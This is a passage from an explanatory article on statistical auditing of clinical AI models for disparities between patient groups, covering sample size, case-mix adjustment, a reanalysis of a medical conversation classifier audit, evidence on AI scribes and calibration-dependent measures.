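Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many cases. In the second hypothetical example, an audit with 3,000 cases per group would detect the 3-point psychiatry gap only about 70% of the time. If a tenth of psychiatry patients have the condition, that audit would need 30,000 psychiatry visits from each group.

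*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes counting only the part of a gap that sampling error can't explain, which is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the gap's interval. A 3-point gap with a margin of error of 2.3 points would count as 0.7, and the same gap with a margin of 7 points would count as zero. This keeps auditors from pursuing gaps that may be noise. But a very small group will usually score zero even if the model serves it badly, so a zero is not evidence of equal performance.

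These formulas assume that cases are independent, which is often false because patients return. In *Same Model, Different People*, one comparison of sensitivity by race uses 43 and 31 hospital stays from only 38 and 24 patients. Ignoring such repeats can change an audit's conclusion. Herlihy and colleagues analyzed 4,282 speech recordings from 105 speakers. When they treated the recordings as independent, the effect of race on transcription errors seemed to depend on gender (p below 0.001). The evidence for this disappeared once they averaged each speaker's errors across recordings.

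Very small cells need special methods too. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that bootstrap intervals, which an auditor gets by repeatedly resampling the data, are unreliable when samples are extremely small. Herlihy and colleagues found that estimating the variance separately in each small group made intervals too narrow, while estimating it from all groups together made them about right.

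### Fixing the categories before seeing the results

An auditor who tries enough categories will find one that appears to explain a gap. Suppose an audit has 100 cases per group and an error rate of about 20%, and the auditor sorts the cases into 20 strata by something irrelevant, such as digits in the record number. Chance variation in the groups' shares and the strata's error rates will typically produce a mix component of about 2 points in either direction. If the auditor tries ten such sortings and keeps the one that shrinks the gap most, that one will appear to explain about 3 points of the gap on average.

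Choosing visit categories after seeing the results is just as risky. Suppose the model misses 30% of group A's cases and 33% of group B's in each of ten specialties, with 300 cases per group in each specialty. In any one specialty, B has about a one in five chance of appearing to do no worse than A. The chance of this happening in at least one of the ten is about 90%, and an auditor who reported only that specialty would make the model look fair. This problem applies to an audit of a medical conversation classifier whose auditors chose specialties after seeing the results.

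The remedy is to write down the categories, the rule for merging small strata and the performance measure before calculating any results by group. An auditor who doesn't know which categories matter can use half of the patients to choose them and the other half to test the gap between groups.

Testing many strata also produces false alarms. If an auditor tests 158 subgroups at the 5% level and no real differences exist, about eight will still look significant. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* examined 158 subgroups of intensive care patients, chosen in advance, for disagreement between two models' AUCs. After correction for the number of tests, only one subgroup, patients with a cardiac diagnosis, had both a distinguishable disagreement and enough patients for a reliable test. Cardiac patients aged 80 or over had the highest vulnerability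 score, which combines disagreement with the death rate, but were too few to draw a conclusion from.

Software can also search for categories. Bissoto and colleagues used it to sort X-rays into 15 clusters of similar images. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the clusters, compared with 80% to 94% across recorded categories such as age, sex and type of image. Clustering is a good way to find problems that the recorded categories miss, but the clusters may be unsuitable for adjustment. The least accurate cluster consisted mostly of images that the model had marked positive, and adjusting for clusters like this would partly remove the model's errors from the comparison.

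### Testing whether the gap differs between visit types

A single adjusted gap is a poor summary if the gap varies widely between visit types. The Breslow-Day test checks for this. It starts from the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio and calculates how many of B's cases the model would miss in each stratum if that ratio held everywhere. It then compares these numbers with the actual misses:

$$X^2 = \sum_k \frac{(a_k - E_k)^2}{V_k}$$

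Here $a_k$ is the actual number of B's cases missed in stratum $k$, $E_k$ is the expected number and $V_k$ is the variance of $a_k$. In the earlier example with 1,000 visits per group, the common odds ratio was 1.18, which implies 47.0 misses in primary care and 198.9 in psychiatry. The actual numbers were 48 and 198. The test statistic is 0.06, and chance alone would produce a larger one about 80% of the time.

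A regression can test the same thing with an interaction term:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{miss})}{P(\text{detected})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 B + \beta_2 S + \beta_3 (B \times S)$$

$B$ is 1 for patients in group B and $S$ is 1 for psychiatry visits. If $\beta_3$ is zero, B's odds ratio is the same in both visit types. Both tests compare odds, which can lead to a different conclusion than comparing percentage points. In the example, B's disadvantage in percentage points is larger in psychiatry (3 against 2), but its odds ratio is larger in primary care (1.23 against 1.15). An auditor should decide in advance which scale matters. Percentage points usually reflect the number of patients harmed more closely.

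These tests need a lot of data. With two strata of equal size, detecting a difference between two gaps takes about four times as many cases as detecting an average gap of the same size. Weak evidence of a difference can therefore be mistaken for consistency. *Prediction of Moderate-to-Severe Sepsis-Associated Acute Kidney Injury* describes its model's performance as highly consistent across most subgroups, where I² was 60% or less. I² estimates the share of the variation between results that chance does not explain, and 60% is a substantial share.

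When strata are sparse, an auditor can use partial pooling, which moves each stratum's estimate towards the overall average, and moves uncertain estimates the most. In a version that Herlihy and colleagues tested, the pooled estimate for a stratum is

$$\hat{\mu}_k = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma_k^2}\,(Z_k - \mu)$$

where $Z_k$ is the stratum's raw result, $\sigma_k$ is its standard error, $\mu$ is the overall average and $\tau$ is how much true results vary between strata. Suppose the average gap is 3 points, true gaps vary by about 4 points, and one clinic has a raw gap of 20 points. With 30 cases per group, the standard error is about 12 points, and the pooled estimate is only 4.7 points. With 3,000 cases per group, it is nearly 19.

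Herlihy and colleagues tested three methods of this kind on the diabetes data, and all were much more accurate than raw estimates, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) found the same in every simulation of subgroup results from clinical trials. But partial pooling can hide a model's real failure on one group at a small clinic, so an auditor should publish the raw figures alongside the pooled ones.

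### "No significant difference" and "no difference"

A test that finds no significant difference may have had too few patients. *Development and validation of a prediction model for postoperative cerebral edema progression* describes its model as performing consistently across subgroups of 54 to 142 patients because every p-value was above 0.05. AUC was 0.903 for one type of brain surgery and 0.887 for another. Judging by the published intervals, the true difference could be anywhere from about 0.11 in favour of the first type to 0.07 in favour of the second. In the hypotension study, a difference of only 0.033 between elective and emergency operations was significant because there were 10,204 operations.

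To show that a gap is negligible, an auditor needs an equivalence margin, which is the largest gap that would not matter. If the whole confidence interval lies within the margin, the audit supports equivalence. If the whole interval lies outside it, there is a meaningful gap. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

Inconclusive results are also fragile. In *Same Model, Different People*, changing the numerical settings used to run the same models reversed 6 of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts whose interval included the pass mark, but none of the 43 whose interval excluded it.

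### The prior authorisation audit

The vendor's audit of prior authorisation software uses most of these ideas. The software reads a patient's records, applies the insurer's guideline for the treatment and recommends either approval or escalation to a human reviewer. It never recommends denial. The vendor compared the software's recommendations with nurses' decisions in 7,166 cases under 27 medical-necessity guidelines. Counting any disagreement as an error, it found 230 wrong approvals and 203 unnecessary escalations, an error rate of 6%.

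The vendor compared error rates rather than approval rates, because patients in different groups may need different treatments under different guidelines. It set an equivalence margin of 5 percentage points in advance. It then used logistic regression to adjust for the guideline and one other patient characteristic at a time, and calculated each group's average error rate as if the groups had the same mix of guidelines.

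| Groups compared | Cases | Error rates | 95% interval for the unadjusted gap (points) | Adjusted intervals all within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women / men | 3,961 / 2,544 | 5.8% / 6.3% | −1.7 to 0.7 | Yes |
| Aged 22–50 / 51 and over | 2,241 / 4,545 | 5.8% / 6.3% | −1.7 to 0.7 | Yes |
| Lower / higher income, judged by insurance | 358 / 1,571 | 5.9% / 5.7% | −2.6 to 2.8 | Yes |
| Non-White / White | 164 / 757 | 6.7% / 7.3% | −4.8 to 3.7 | No |

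The result for race was inconclusive. The records gave no race for 87% of patients, and the non-White group had only about 11 errors. The unadjusted interval for race fell within the margin, but the test had only a 51% chance of detecting a 5-point gap, below the 80% the vendor required. After adjustment for guideline, the estimated gap was less than 0.3 points in every version of the main analysis, but each interval extended beyond 5 points on at least one side. The vendor was right not to call this evidence of equal performance.

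The favourable results for sex, age and income are more convincing, but they have limits. A 5-point margin is wide when the overall error rate is 6%, since a group with an error rate of 11% would still be within it. The error rate also combines two kinds of error with different consequences. An unnecessary escalation delays care, whereas a wrong approval mainly costs the insurer money, so two groups could have equal error rates even if one had far more delays. The regression also had no interaction term between group and guideline, so it could have missed a gap confined to a few guidelines.

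### What KAISEN found by breaking an audit's assumptions

The true gap is unknown in real data, so it is hard to tell whether an audit gave the right answer. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) simulated patients with known disparities, then violated the audit's assumptions one at a time. Their benchmark covers 16 diseases, with 12,000 patients in each simulated cohort, and 15 patient characteristics such as race, income and insurance. The results describe how audits behave and do not estimate disparities in real clinics.

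The number of patients in the smallest group had a large effect on which gaps were significant. Each gap is the larger of the difference in sensitivity and the difference in false positive rate. The gap by race averaged 27 points and was significant in 11 of the 16 diseases. The gap by food security was smaller, at 19 points, but was significant in all 16. The smallest racial group had only about 9 patients with the disease on average, whereas the smaller food security group had 123. The gap by age was 11 points and was never significant, but the audit could reliably detect only age gaps of 33 points or more. Roy and colleagues recommend printing this minimum detectable gap next to every result.

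They also tested a diagnostic for identifying the cause of a disparity. The two possible causes were the model's reliance on misleading features and frequent errors in one group's recorded diagnoses. The diagnostic was correct in all 144 cases where at most one cause was present and it had the right features to examine. When both causes were present, it always identified only one, the model in 21 of 48 runs and the diagnoses in the other 27.

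When the researchers gave it the wrong features to examine, it failed to identify the model as the cause in any of 48 runs. It reported no material disparity in 36 runs and attributed the disparity to the diagnoses in the other 12. It gave no warning that anything was wrong. An auditor who sorts visits by the wrong category faces a similar risk, because a mix component near zero can mean either that case mix is irrelevant or that the auditor left out the category that matters.

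In a later test of repairs, setting a separate decision threshold for each insurance group narrowed the gap in all 48 runs. Recalibrating the predictions for each group usually improved calibration but narrowed the gap in only 19 runs. The researchers also tested monitoring, using an alarm set to sound when the gap widened. At the middle of three alarm settings, all 27 false alarms came from one of the three sets of simulated patients, and 7 of the 8 missed changes came from a different set. An alarm that works well at one hospital may therefore work badly at another.

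## A worked case: the audit of a medical conversation classifier

Abridge, an American company that makes software to summarise medical visits, published an early audit that traced gaps between patient groups to the kind of visit. Two of its employees, Ferracane and Konam (2021), in *Towards Fairness in Classifying Medical Conversations into SOAP Sections*, tested a model that sorts what people say during a visit into the sections of a SOAP note. This is a common format for clinical notes in the United States, with four sections:

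- Subjective: what the patient reports, such as symptoms and past illnesses
- Objective: what the clinician measures or observes
- Assessment: the diagnosis
- Plan: treatments, tests and future appointments

The model gives each utterance one of these labels, or "none" for small talk and anything else that doesn't belong in a note. It was meant to point patients to the important parts of their own conversation, usually the Plan. If the model missed a Plan utterance, a patient might forget to fill a prescription or book a test.

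The model followed a design from *Towards an Automated SOAP Note* (Schloss and Konam, 2020) and read each utterance in the context of the ones around it. For that earlier work, trained annotators labeled the utterances by writing a SOAP note for each conversation and marking which utterances supported each line. An utterance that supported a line in the Plan was labeled Plan, and one that supported nothing was labeled "none".

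The audit covered 5,000 conversations with 1.15 million utterances, of which 3.3% belonged to the Plan section and 2.1% to the Objective section. People had transcribed the conversations by hand, so the audit could not detect gaps caused by speech recognition, an important omission for a product that works from recordings. Schloss and Konam give an example in which speech recognition turns "start you on baby aspirin" into "start you baby as per him", which removes the treatment from the text.

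### Ninety comparisons

Ferracane and Konam compared 18 groups that they considered disadvantaged with 11 reference groups, such as Black patients with White patients and uninsured patients with privately insured ones. They did this for each of the five labels, for a total of 90 comparisons. One of the 18 groups, patients with mental illness, was really a visit type, because the company had no direct data on this and the researchers used patients seeing a psychiatrist as a stand-in.

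They used three measures:

| Measure | Calculation | Range treated as fair |
|---|---|---|
| Average odds difference | Average of the gap in sensitivity and the gap in false positive rate | −0.1 to 0.1 |
| Equal opportunity ratio | Disadvantaged group's sensitivity divided by the reference group's | 0.8 to 1.25 |
| False omission rate ratio | Reference group's false omission rate divided by the disadvantaged group's | 0.8 to 1.25 |

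The limits derive from US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission guidelines. For all three measures, a value below the range means the model works better for the reference group. For example, a false omission rate ratio of 0.69 means the disadvantaged group's rate is 1/0.69, or 1.45, times the reference group's.

To check whether a gap could be due to chance, the researchers shuffled the data between the two groups 1,000 times and recalculated the measure each time. They counted a gap as significant if fewer than 1% of the shuffles produced one as large.

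Seven of the 90 comparisons showed a significant gap in favour of the reference group, each on only one of the three measures. Five were in the false omission rate and two in sensitivity. The paper's appendix also reports nine comparisons that went beyond the limits in the other direction. For instance, the false omission rate ratio for the Plan was 1.69 for patients on Medicaid compared with privately insured patients. The model therefore had no consistent bias against the disadvantaged groups, though it could still have served some of them badly.

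Only one comparison fell outside the limits on all three measures. For incarcerated patients, the model's sensitivity for Objective utterances was 63% of its sensitivity for patients living at home. Ferracane and Konam set this result aside because it rested on only 75 utterances. That was reasonable, but the audit therefore doesn't show whether the model performed badly for incarcerated patients.

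Other results are also based on few patients. Conversations averaged about 230 utterances, so the 7,970 utterances from incarcerated patients come from roughly 35 conversations, and the 12,518 from uninsured patients from roughly 54. If the researchers shuffled single utterances rather than whole conversations, they would have overstated the significance of their results.

### From "blood work" to visit type

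To find out why the model did worse for some groups, Ferracane and Konam first looked at the words in the conversations. They used local mutual information, which scores how strongly a word or phrase indicates a label. In its usual form, the score for word $w$ and label $c$ is

$$LMI(w,c) = p(w,c)\,\log\frac{p(c \mid w)}{p(c)}$$

Here $p(w,c)$ is how often the word and the label occur together, $p(c \mid w)$ is how often the label applies when the word is present, and $p(c)$ is how often it applies overall. A word gets a high score if it is common and concentrated under one label. The researchers expected the model to do worse for a group whose conversations lacked the highest-scoring words.

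"Blood" and "blood work" were strong signs of a Plan utterance, presumably because doctors often end a visit by ordering a blood test. Both were less prominent in the conversations of Asian patients, Hispanic female patients and incarcerated patients. Words about the future, such as "next" and "months", were also less prominent in incarcerated patients' visits. A group may hear less about blood tests because it sees different kinds of doctors, so the researchers looked at which specialties each group visited.

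In five of the seven cases, the auditors found specialties that were more common in the disadvantaged group. They left out that group's visits to these specialties and recalculated the false omission rate ratio.

| Section | Groups compared | Specialty left out | Ratio before | Ratio after | Harder for all patients? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Asian / White | Cardiology, ophthalmology | 0.69 | 0.83 | Yes |
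| Plan | Hispanic female / White male | Allergy | 0.71 | 0.82 | No |
| Plan | Incarcerated / living at home | Infectious disease | 0.71 | 0.82 | No |
| Objective | Uninsured / privately insured | Infectious disease | 0.67 | 1.71 | Yes |
| Objective | Aged 65 and over / 18–64 | Ophthalmology | 0.69 | 0.75 | No |

The ratio rose above 0.8 in the first four cases but stayed below 0.8 for older patients. (According to the paper's text, the researchers also left out older patients' visits to internists, but the paper's table lists only ophthalmologists.) The researchers concluded that the type of visit can sometimes account for a disparity entirely.

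The last column matters because visit mix can explain a gap only if the visits are harder within each group. For Asian and uninsured patients, the excluded specialties were harder for the model regardless of the patient's group. Allergy visits were harder only for Hispanic patients, so excluding them removed the visits in which the model did worse for Hispanic patients than for others, which is the kind of disparity an audit is supposed to find. The researchers did not find that infectious disease visits were harder for both incarcerated patients and others, so visit mix is not a convincing explanation for that gap either.

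The researchers also chose the specialties after seeing the results, which weakens all five explanations. Sensitivity in the five cases was between 94% and 99% of the reference group's, so the model found a similar share of Plan and Objective utterances for both groups. A false omission rate can differ just because such utterances are more common in one group's visits.

The last two of the seven cases concerned the label "none". The model recognised small talk 22% less often in Black patients' visits than in White patients' visits, and 24% less often for Black female patients than for White male patients. The same words were typical of small talk in all groups. Ferracane and Konam saw no clear harm in these differences and did not investigate whether visit type explained them.

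Every utterance gets exactly one label, so any small talk that the model fails to recognise ends up in a section of the note. Black patients may have had to read through more irrelevant text to find their instructions. This was one of the better-measured gaps in the audit, since Black patients contributed 152,044 utterances, about four times as many as Asian patients.

### Leaving visits out of both groups

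As Ferracane and Konam describe their method, they left visits out of the disadvantaged group only, which would make almost any gap look smaller. Suppose two groups have the same mix of visits and the model works equally well for both. In each group, 5% of utterances come from a specialty where the false omission rate is 10%, and the rate is 2% everywhere else. The overall rate is 2.4% for both groups, so the ratio is 1. If an auditor leaves that specialty out of one group, that group's rate falls to 2.0% and the ratio becomes 1.2, although neither the model nor the patients have changed.

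A fairer test leaves the same specialties out of both groups. The paper doesn't report this test, but its figures allow a rough calculation. Cardiology and ophthalmology together made up 6.3% of the Asian group's Plan utterances and 3.8% of the White group's. The calculation assumes that these shares also apply to the utterances that the model did not mark as Plan, which are the ones used to compute the false omission rate. It also assumes that utterances from the two specialties are equally difficult to classify in both groups.

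Set the White group's overall false omission rate to 1. The Asian group's rate is then 1/0.69 = 1.45 with all visits, and 1/0.83 = 1.20 without the two specialties. If $h$ is the rate within the two specialties, then

$$\frac{1}{0.69} = 0.063\,h + 0.937 \times \frac{1}{0.83}$$

This gives $h$ = 5.1, so the model missed Plan utterances in these specialties about five times as often as in White patients' visits overall. Without the two specialties, the White group's rate would be (1 − 0.038 × 5.1) / 0.962 = 0.84. Excluding them from both groups gives a ratio of 0.84 / 1.20, or 0.70, almost the same as the original 0.69.

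The same steps give a different result for uninsured patients. Infectious disease visits made up 6.3% of their visits, compared with 1.7% for privately insured patients.

| False omission rate ratio | Asian / White, Plan | Uninsured / privately insured, Objective |
|---|---|---|
| All visits | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Specialties left out of the disadvantaged group only | 0.83 | 1.71 |
| Specialties left out of both groups | 0.70 | 1.30 |
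| Both groups standardised to the reference group's mix | 0.74 | 1.21 |

Visit mix seems to explain the gap for uninsured patients. The model did better for them than for privately insured patients when infectious disease visits were left out of both groups. But visit mix explains little of the gap for Asian patients. Their greater share of cardiology and ophthalmology visits accounts for only about 0.10 of the 0.45 difference in rates under Kitagawa's formula. If the auditors had left these visits out of the White group alone, the ratio would have fallen to 0.58, and the model would have looked even worse for Asian patients.

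The result for Asian patients doesn't depend much on the assumption of equal difficulty. The ratio would stay below 0.8 as long as the model's false omission rate for White patients was at least about twice as high in the two specialties as in their visits overall. This is likely, because the audit found these specialties significantly harder regardless of race. The result for uninsured patients is less certain. In that group, 6.3% of roughly 54 conversations is about three, and the calculation implies that the model's false omission rate in those three was 15 times the privately insured group's average. With so few conversations, one unusual visit could have produced much of that figure.

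For Hispanic female and incarcerated patients, the same calculation gives ratios of about 0.74 and 0.76, also below 0.8. But the assumption of equal difficulty is doubtful in these two cases, because the audit didn't find the specialties harder for everyone. Visit mix is a good explanation for one of the five gaps and at most a partial one for the rest. Excluding visits from only one group can show where its errors are concentrated, but not whether a difference in mix caused the gap. To test that, an auditor should treat both groups alike and also report the gap within the specialty.

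### What is known about AI scribes

AI scribes such as Abridge's, which draft the whole note, have largely replaced software that highlights parts of a conversation. A scribe usually turns speech into text, identifies who said what, and then writes a summary. Each step could work less well for some patients than for others.

Published evaluations rarely check this. Ekstrom (2026), in *Beyond Time Saved*, looked at six peer-reviewed evaluations of scribes in real clinics, including one of Abridge's scribe that covered about 2.5 million visits. None compared performance by patients' language, demographic group or the complexity of the visit. The six are not a full survey, and hospitals may have done such checks without publishing them. Ekstrom recommends auditing scribes in stages, starting with word error rates by language and accent, then errors about who was speaking, and finally omissions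 from the note. Separating these stages would also help an auditor of case mix, because a noisy room mainly affects word error rates, while a crowded room mainly affects errors about who was speaking.

The limited evidence on visit type comes mostly from clinicians' impressions. Van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues studied 12 Dutch general practitioners over 535 consultations, about half of them with a scribe (*Ambient scribe in general practice*, 2026). The doctors found that summaries tended to be worse for follow-up visits, telephone calls, consultations with several people in the room, visits about several complaints, and patients who switched between languages. Some found the scribe most useful for long, complex consultations, while others found it more accurate for short, simple ones.

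The US Veterans Health Administration measured quality more directly by giving 11 AI scribes recordings of five simulated primary care visits. Reviewers scored the notes out of 50 without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. According to EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes*, the AI scribes averaged 20.3 for a visit about back pain with background noise, compared with 43.8 for clinicians who worked from the same recording. For a visit about chest pain in which doctor and patient wore masks, the scores were 34.8 and 42.2. The clinicians did about equally well on both visits, so the noisy recording was still intelligible to people. But because the only noisy recording was also the only one about back pain, the test can't separate the effects of the noise and the complaint. Recording each visit both with and without noise would have made it possible to separate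 them.

#### Race and accent

The best evidence on race concerns speech recognition rather than finished notes. *Beyond Time Saved* (Ronquillo, 2026) describes a test of four speech recognition systems on conversations between nurses and patients during home visits in the United States. All four made significantly more errors for Black patients than for White patients. *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era* reports that one commercial system had a median word error rate of 50% for Black patients and 33% for White patients. All of the recordings came from home care, so differences in how often the groups use emergency departments or specialists can't explain this gap. The groups could still have differed in their illnesses or in how noisy their homes were.

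A gap in speech recognition doesn't necessarily produce an equal gap in the notes. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (2026) cites a test in which transcripts contained an average of 13.9 errors per note, of which 19.5%, or fewer than three, reached the note. The summary might therefore remove much of the disadvantage, or it might remove only harmless errors and leave the serious ones. An auditor would need to check the notes to find out.

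An audit can hold the visit fixed by playing the same conversation in different voices. Draper, Leake and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries*, using five scripted consultations and seven English accents. They found no significant difference in a scribe's errors between the patients' accents (p = 0.85) or the doctors' accents. This design rules out case mix as an explanation more cleanly than an audit of real visits can. But five scripts are few, and real patients with different accents may also differ in vocabulary and phrasing, which the scripts kept the same. In a separate test of speech recognition, accuracy was much lower for people with a phonological impairment, a difficulty with the sound patterns of speech.

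#### Interpreters

Patients who need an interpreter present a different problem, because an AI scribe can copy the interpreter's mistakes. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) acted out five visits in Spanish and English with 20 deliberate interpreting errors. Of the two AI scribes, one copied 11 of these errors into its notes and the other copied 12.

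The errors were much more likely to reach the note when they altered the patient's words. The two scribes copied 8 and 10 of the 10 errors in what patients said, but only 3 and 2 of the 10 errors in what clinicians said. In one scene, a parent said in Spanish that a child was wheezing, and the interpreter left this out. One scribe recovered the wheezing from the Spanish, but the other left it out too. Twenty scripted errors are too few to estimate precise rates, but the difference is large.

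Patients who speak fluent English don't have interpreted visits, so an auditor can't remove this problem by comparing groups within those visits. Comparing a scribe's note with a careful human note of the same interpreted visit would be more useful. If the scribe adds errors there that it doesn't add in English-language visits, the extra errors affect only patients who speak other languages.

Family members can cause similar confusion. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports that drafts sometimes recorded symptoms described by someone other than the patient, and in one case attributed a spouse's transplant to the patient. If one group brings relatives to appointments more often, an auditor could treat the presence of a third person as a visit type, as long as the records mention it.

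### Which visits get a scribe

An audit of scribe notes covers only the visits in which a clinician turned the scribe on, and clinicians don't do this evenly. In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (2026), Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues analysed 10,344 visits to Stanford's emergency department, where doctors could decide for each patient whether to use a scribe. They used it in 18.2% of visits. The published counts give the following rates by area of the department:

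| Care area | Visits | Scribe used |
|---|---|---|
| Main emergency department | 2,654 | 9.6% |
| Triage and lobby | 3,341 | 10.2% |
| Chair-based care for patients who can walk | 2,925 | 24.6% |
| Telemedicine (a doctor sees patients on site by video) | 1,424 | 39.7% |

Telemedicine made up 14% of all visits but 30% of visits with a scribe. Doctors used the scribe less for urgent cases, with a rate of 11.4% in the second most urgent of five categories and about 19% in the three less urgent ones. The rate varied less by language, at 18.6% for English speakers, 17.4% for Spanish speakers and 15.2% for speakers of other languages.

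This selection can distort an audit in two ways. The notes come disproportionately from telemedicine and less urgent visits, so a pooled error rate would not describe the whole department. And if doctors turn the scribe off when they expect it to do badly, the remaining visits will make it look better than it is. A similar problem may have affected the Dutch study, where some doctors forgot to start the scribe, particularly in urgent or complex cases. Standardising to the mix of all visits can correct for the first distortion but not the second, because the difficult cases within each visit type are still missing.

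Scribe use also varies between clinicians. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time* reports that, in a study of several American health systems, only 32% of the clinicians who had adopted a scribe used it in more than half of their visits. Among the British general practitioners surveyed in *Ambient AI in primary care*, 14% had used a scribe, and use was more common among practice partners and in larger practices. An audit may therefore include almost no patients from small practices or from practices that rely on temporary doctors. An auditor who has a list of all visits, including those without a scribe, can at least report what share of each group's visits the audit covers.

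## Performance measures that change with patient mix

Comparing patient groups within one visit type removes the effect of visit mix. But patients in the same psychiatry clinic or emergency department can still differ in how likely they are to have the condition, and sensitivity, specificity and AUC all depend on how that risk is distributed. Two groups can therefore score differently on these measures even if the model estimates every patient's risk correctly.

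### A model that gets every risk right

Suppose a model gives each patient in a clinic a risk of either 20% or 60% and is well calibrated for both group A and group B. It marks a patient positive if the risk is above 50%. Half of group A's patients have the higher risk, but only a fifth of group B's do.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at 20% risk | 500 | 800 |
| Of these, have the condition | 100 | 160 |
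| Patients at 60% risk | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, have the condition | 300 | 120 |
| Sensitivity | 300 / 400 = 75% | 120 / 280 = 43% |
| Specificity | 400 / 600 = 67% | 640 / 720 = 89% |
| AUC | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% |
| False omission rate | 20% | 20% |

The model classifies two patients with the same risk the same way, whichever group they belong to. Its sensitivity is lower in group B because most of that group's patients with the condition were at low risk, and the model marks low-risk patients negative.

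For a calibrated model, sensitivity follows from the predicted risks alone:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{share marked positive} \times \text{average risk among those marked positive}}{\text{average risk in the whole group}}$$

The expected sensitivity is 0.5 × 60% / 40% = 75% for A and 0.2 × 60% / 28% = 43% for B. An auditor can calculate this for each group and compare it with the actual sensitivity. If they match, the gap between the groups comes from their different risks, not from errors in the predicted risks.

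The size of the gap also depends on the threshold. At 10%, the model would mark everyone positive, so both groups would have a sensitivity of 100%.

The gap is still harmful, since the model misses 57% of B's patients with the condition and 25% of A's. Good calibration also doesn't prove that the model serves B as well as it could. Suppose B's patients had the same risks as A's, but their records lacked the blood test that separates high-risk patients from low-risk ones. The model could then do no better than give all of them a risk of 40%. Those predictions would be perfectly calibrated, but the model would catch none of B's patients with the condition, and its AUC for B would be 0.5. A narrow range of predicted risks can mean that the patients are alike or that the model has little information about them, so an auditor should also check whether both groups' records are equally complete.

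### Which measures move, and with what

Groups A and B differ in both prevalence (the share of patients who have the condition) and the spread of risk. Two more hypothetical groups separate these effects. In group C, only 10% of patients have the condition, but patients with and without it get the same ranges of scores as their counterparts in group A. In group D, 40% have the condition, as in group A, but the risks are further apart, with half of the patients at 5% and half at 75%.

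| Measure | Group A | Group C: lower prevalence | Group D: wider spread of risk | Moves with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 75% | 94% | Spread |
| Specificity | 67% | 67% | 79% | Spread |
| AUC | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.86 | Spread |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 20% | 75% | Both |
| False omission rate | 20% | 4% | 5% | Both |
| Overall error rate | 30% | 32.5% | 15% | Both |
| Calibration | Correct | Risks too high | Correct | Prevalence |

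A difference in prevalence affects calibration only when the model's inputs don't reflect it. Prevalence is lower in groups B and C than in group A. In group B, the inputs reflect this and the model's risks stay correct. In group C they don't, so only 20% of patients given a 60% risk have the condition. If the model's risks are correct for both groups being compared, calibration doesn't change with prevalence or spread, so it is the best measure to check first.

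Positive predictive value was the same for groups A and B only because the model had a single risk level above the threshold. With a full range of risks, positive predictive value would usually be higher in the group with more patients far above the threshold.

Auditors can't avoid the problem by requiring every measure to be equal. If $p$ is the prevalence, then

$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)}$$

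If a model has the same sensitivity and specificity in two groups but prevalence differs between them, its positive predictive value will also differ, as long as it detects some cases and produces some false positives.

### Comparing AUC with the value to expect

A model's AUC can fall when researchers test it at a new hospital, even if the model is still correct. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* (Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg, 2016) compares several ways of finding the cause of the drop.

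One way to compare case mix is to measure the spread of the linear predictor. In a logistic regression, this is the weighted sum of a patient's characteristics that the model converts into a probability. For other kinds of model, an auditor can use the logarithm of the predicted odds. A larger standard deviation means that the patients differ more in risk, which makes them easier to rank.

Another is the model-based c-statistic, which is the AUC to expect if the model's risks were correct for these patients (c-statistic is another name for AUC here). To calculate it, the auditor takes each patient's predicted risk, draws a random outcome with that probability, and computes the AUC for the simulated outcomes. Nieboer and colleagues recommend at least 100 repetitions per patient. With many repetitions the result approaches

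$$AUC_{\text{expected}} = \frac{\sum_{i \neq j} p_i (1 - p_j)\, I_{ij}}{\sum_{i \neq j} p_i (1 - p_j)}$$

where $p_i$ is patient $i$'s predicted risk and $I_{ij}$ is 1 if $p_i$ is larger than $p_j$, one half if they are equal and 0 otherwise. For groups A and B this gives 0.71 and 0.66, the same as the actual values, so the difference in AUC is no evidence against the model.

Nieboer and colleagues tested these tools on simulated patients. In one simulation, the new patients' risks were less spread out, but the model was still correct. AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.88, and the model-based value was also about 0.88, which correctly indicated that the drop was due to case mix. In another, the new patients were more varied, but the predictor had a weaker effect than the model assumed. AUC stayed at 0.92, and only the model-based value of 0.96 showed that the model was performing worse than it should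 have. Similarly, a model can have equal AUCs in two patient groups and still perform worse than it should in one of them.

A permutation test shuffled patients between the old and new data to check whether the two populations were alike. It gave false alarms in 18% to 39% of samples when the model was correct, depending on sample size, but detected the problem in at most 3% of samples when the model was wrong.

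In real data on brain injuries, a model that predicted death within six months had an AUC of 0.71 in the trial used to develop it and between 0.64 and 0.85 in 14 other studies. Two of those studies had almost the same AUC, 0.68 and 0.69. In the first, the model-based AUC was 0.69, so the patients were harder to tell apart. In the second it was 0.77, so the model's weights were wrong for those patients.

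An auditor can do the same for each patient group within a visit type. The intensive care model described earlier had a much lower AUC for patients aged 80 or over than for those under 50, and a model-based AUC for each age group would show whether this difference was expected. But the method relies on the predicted risks, so if these are too extreme for one group, the expected AUC will be too high. If the model lacks information about a group, both the expected and the actual AUC will be low. Auditors therefore need to consider calibration and the completeness of the records when they interpret the result.

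### Predicting admission from the emergency department

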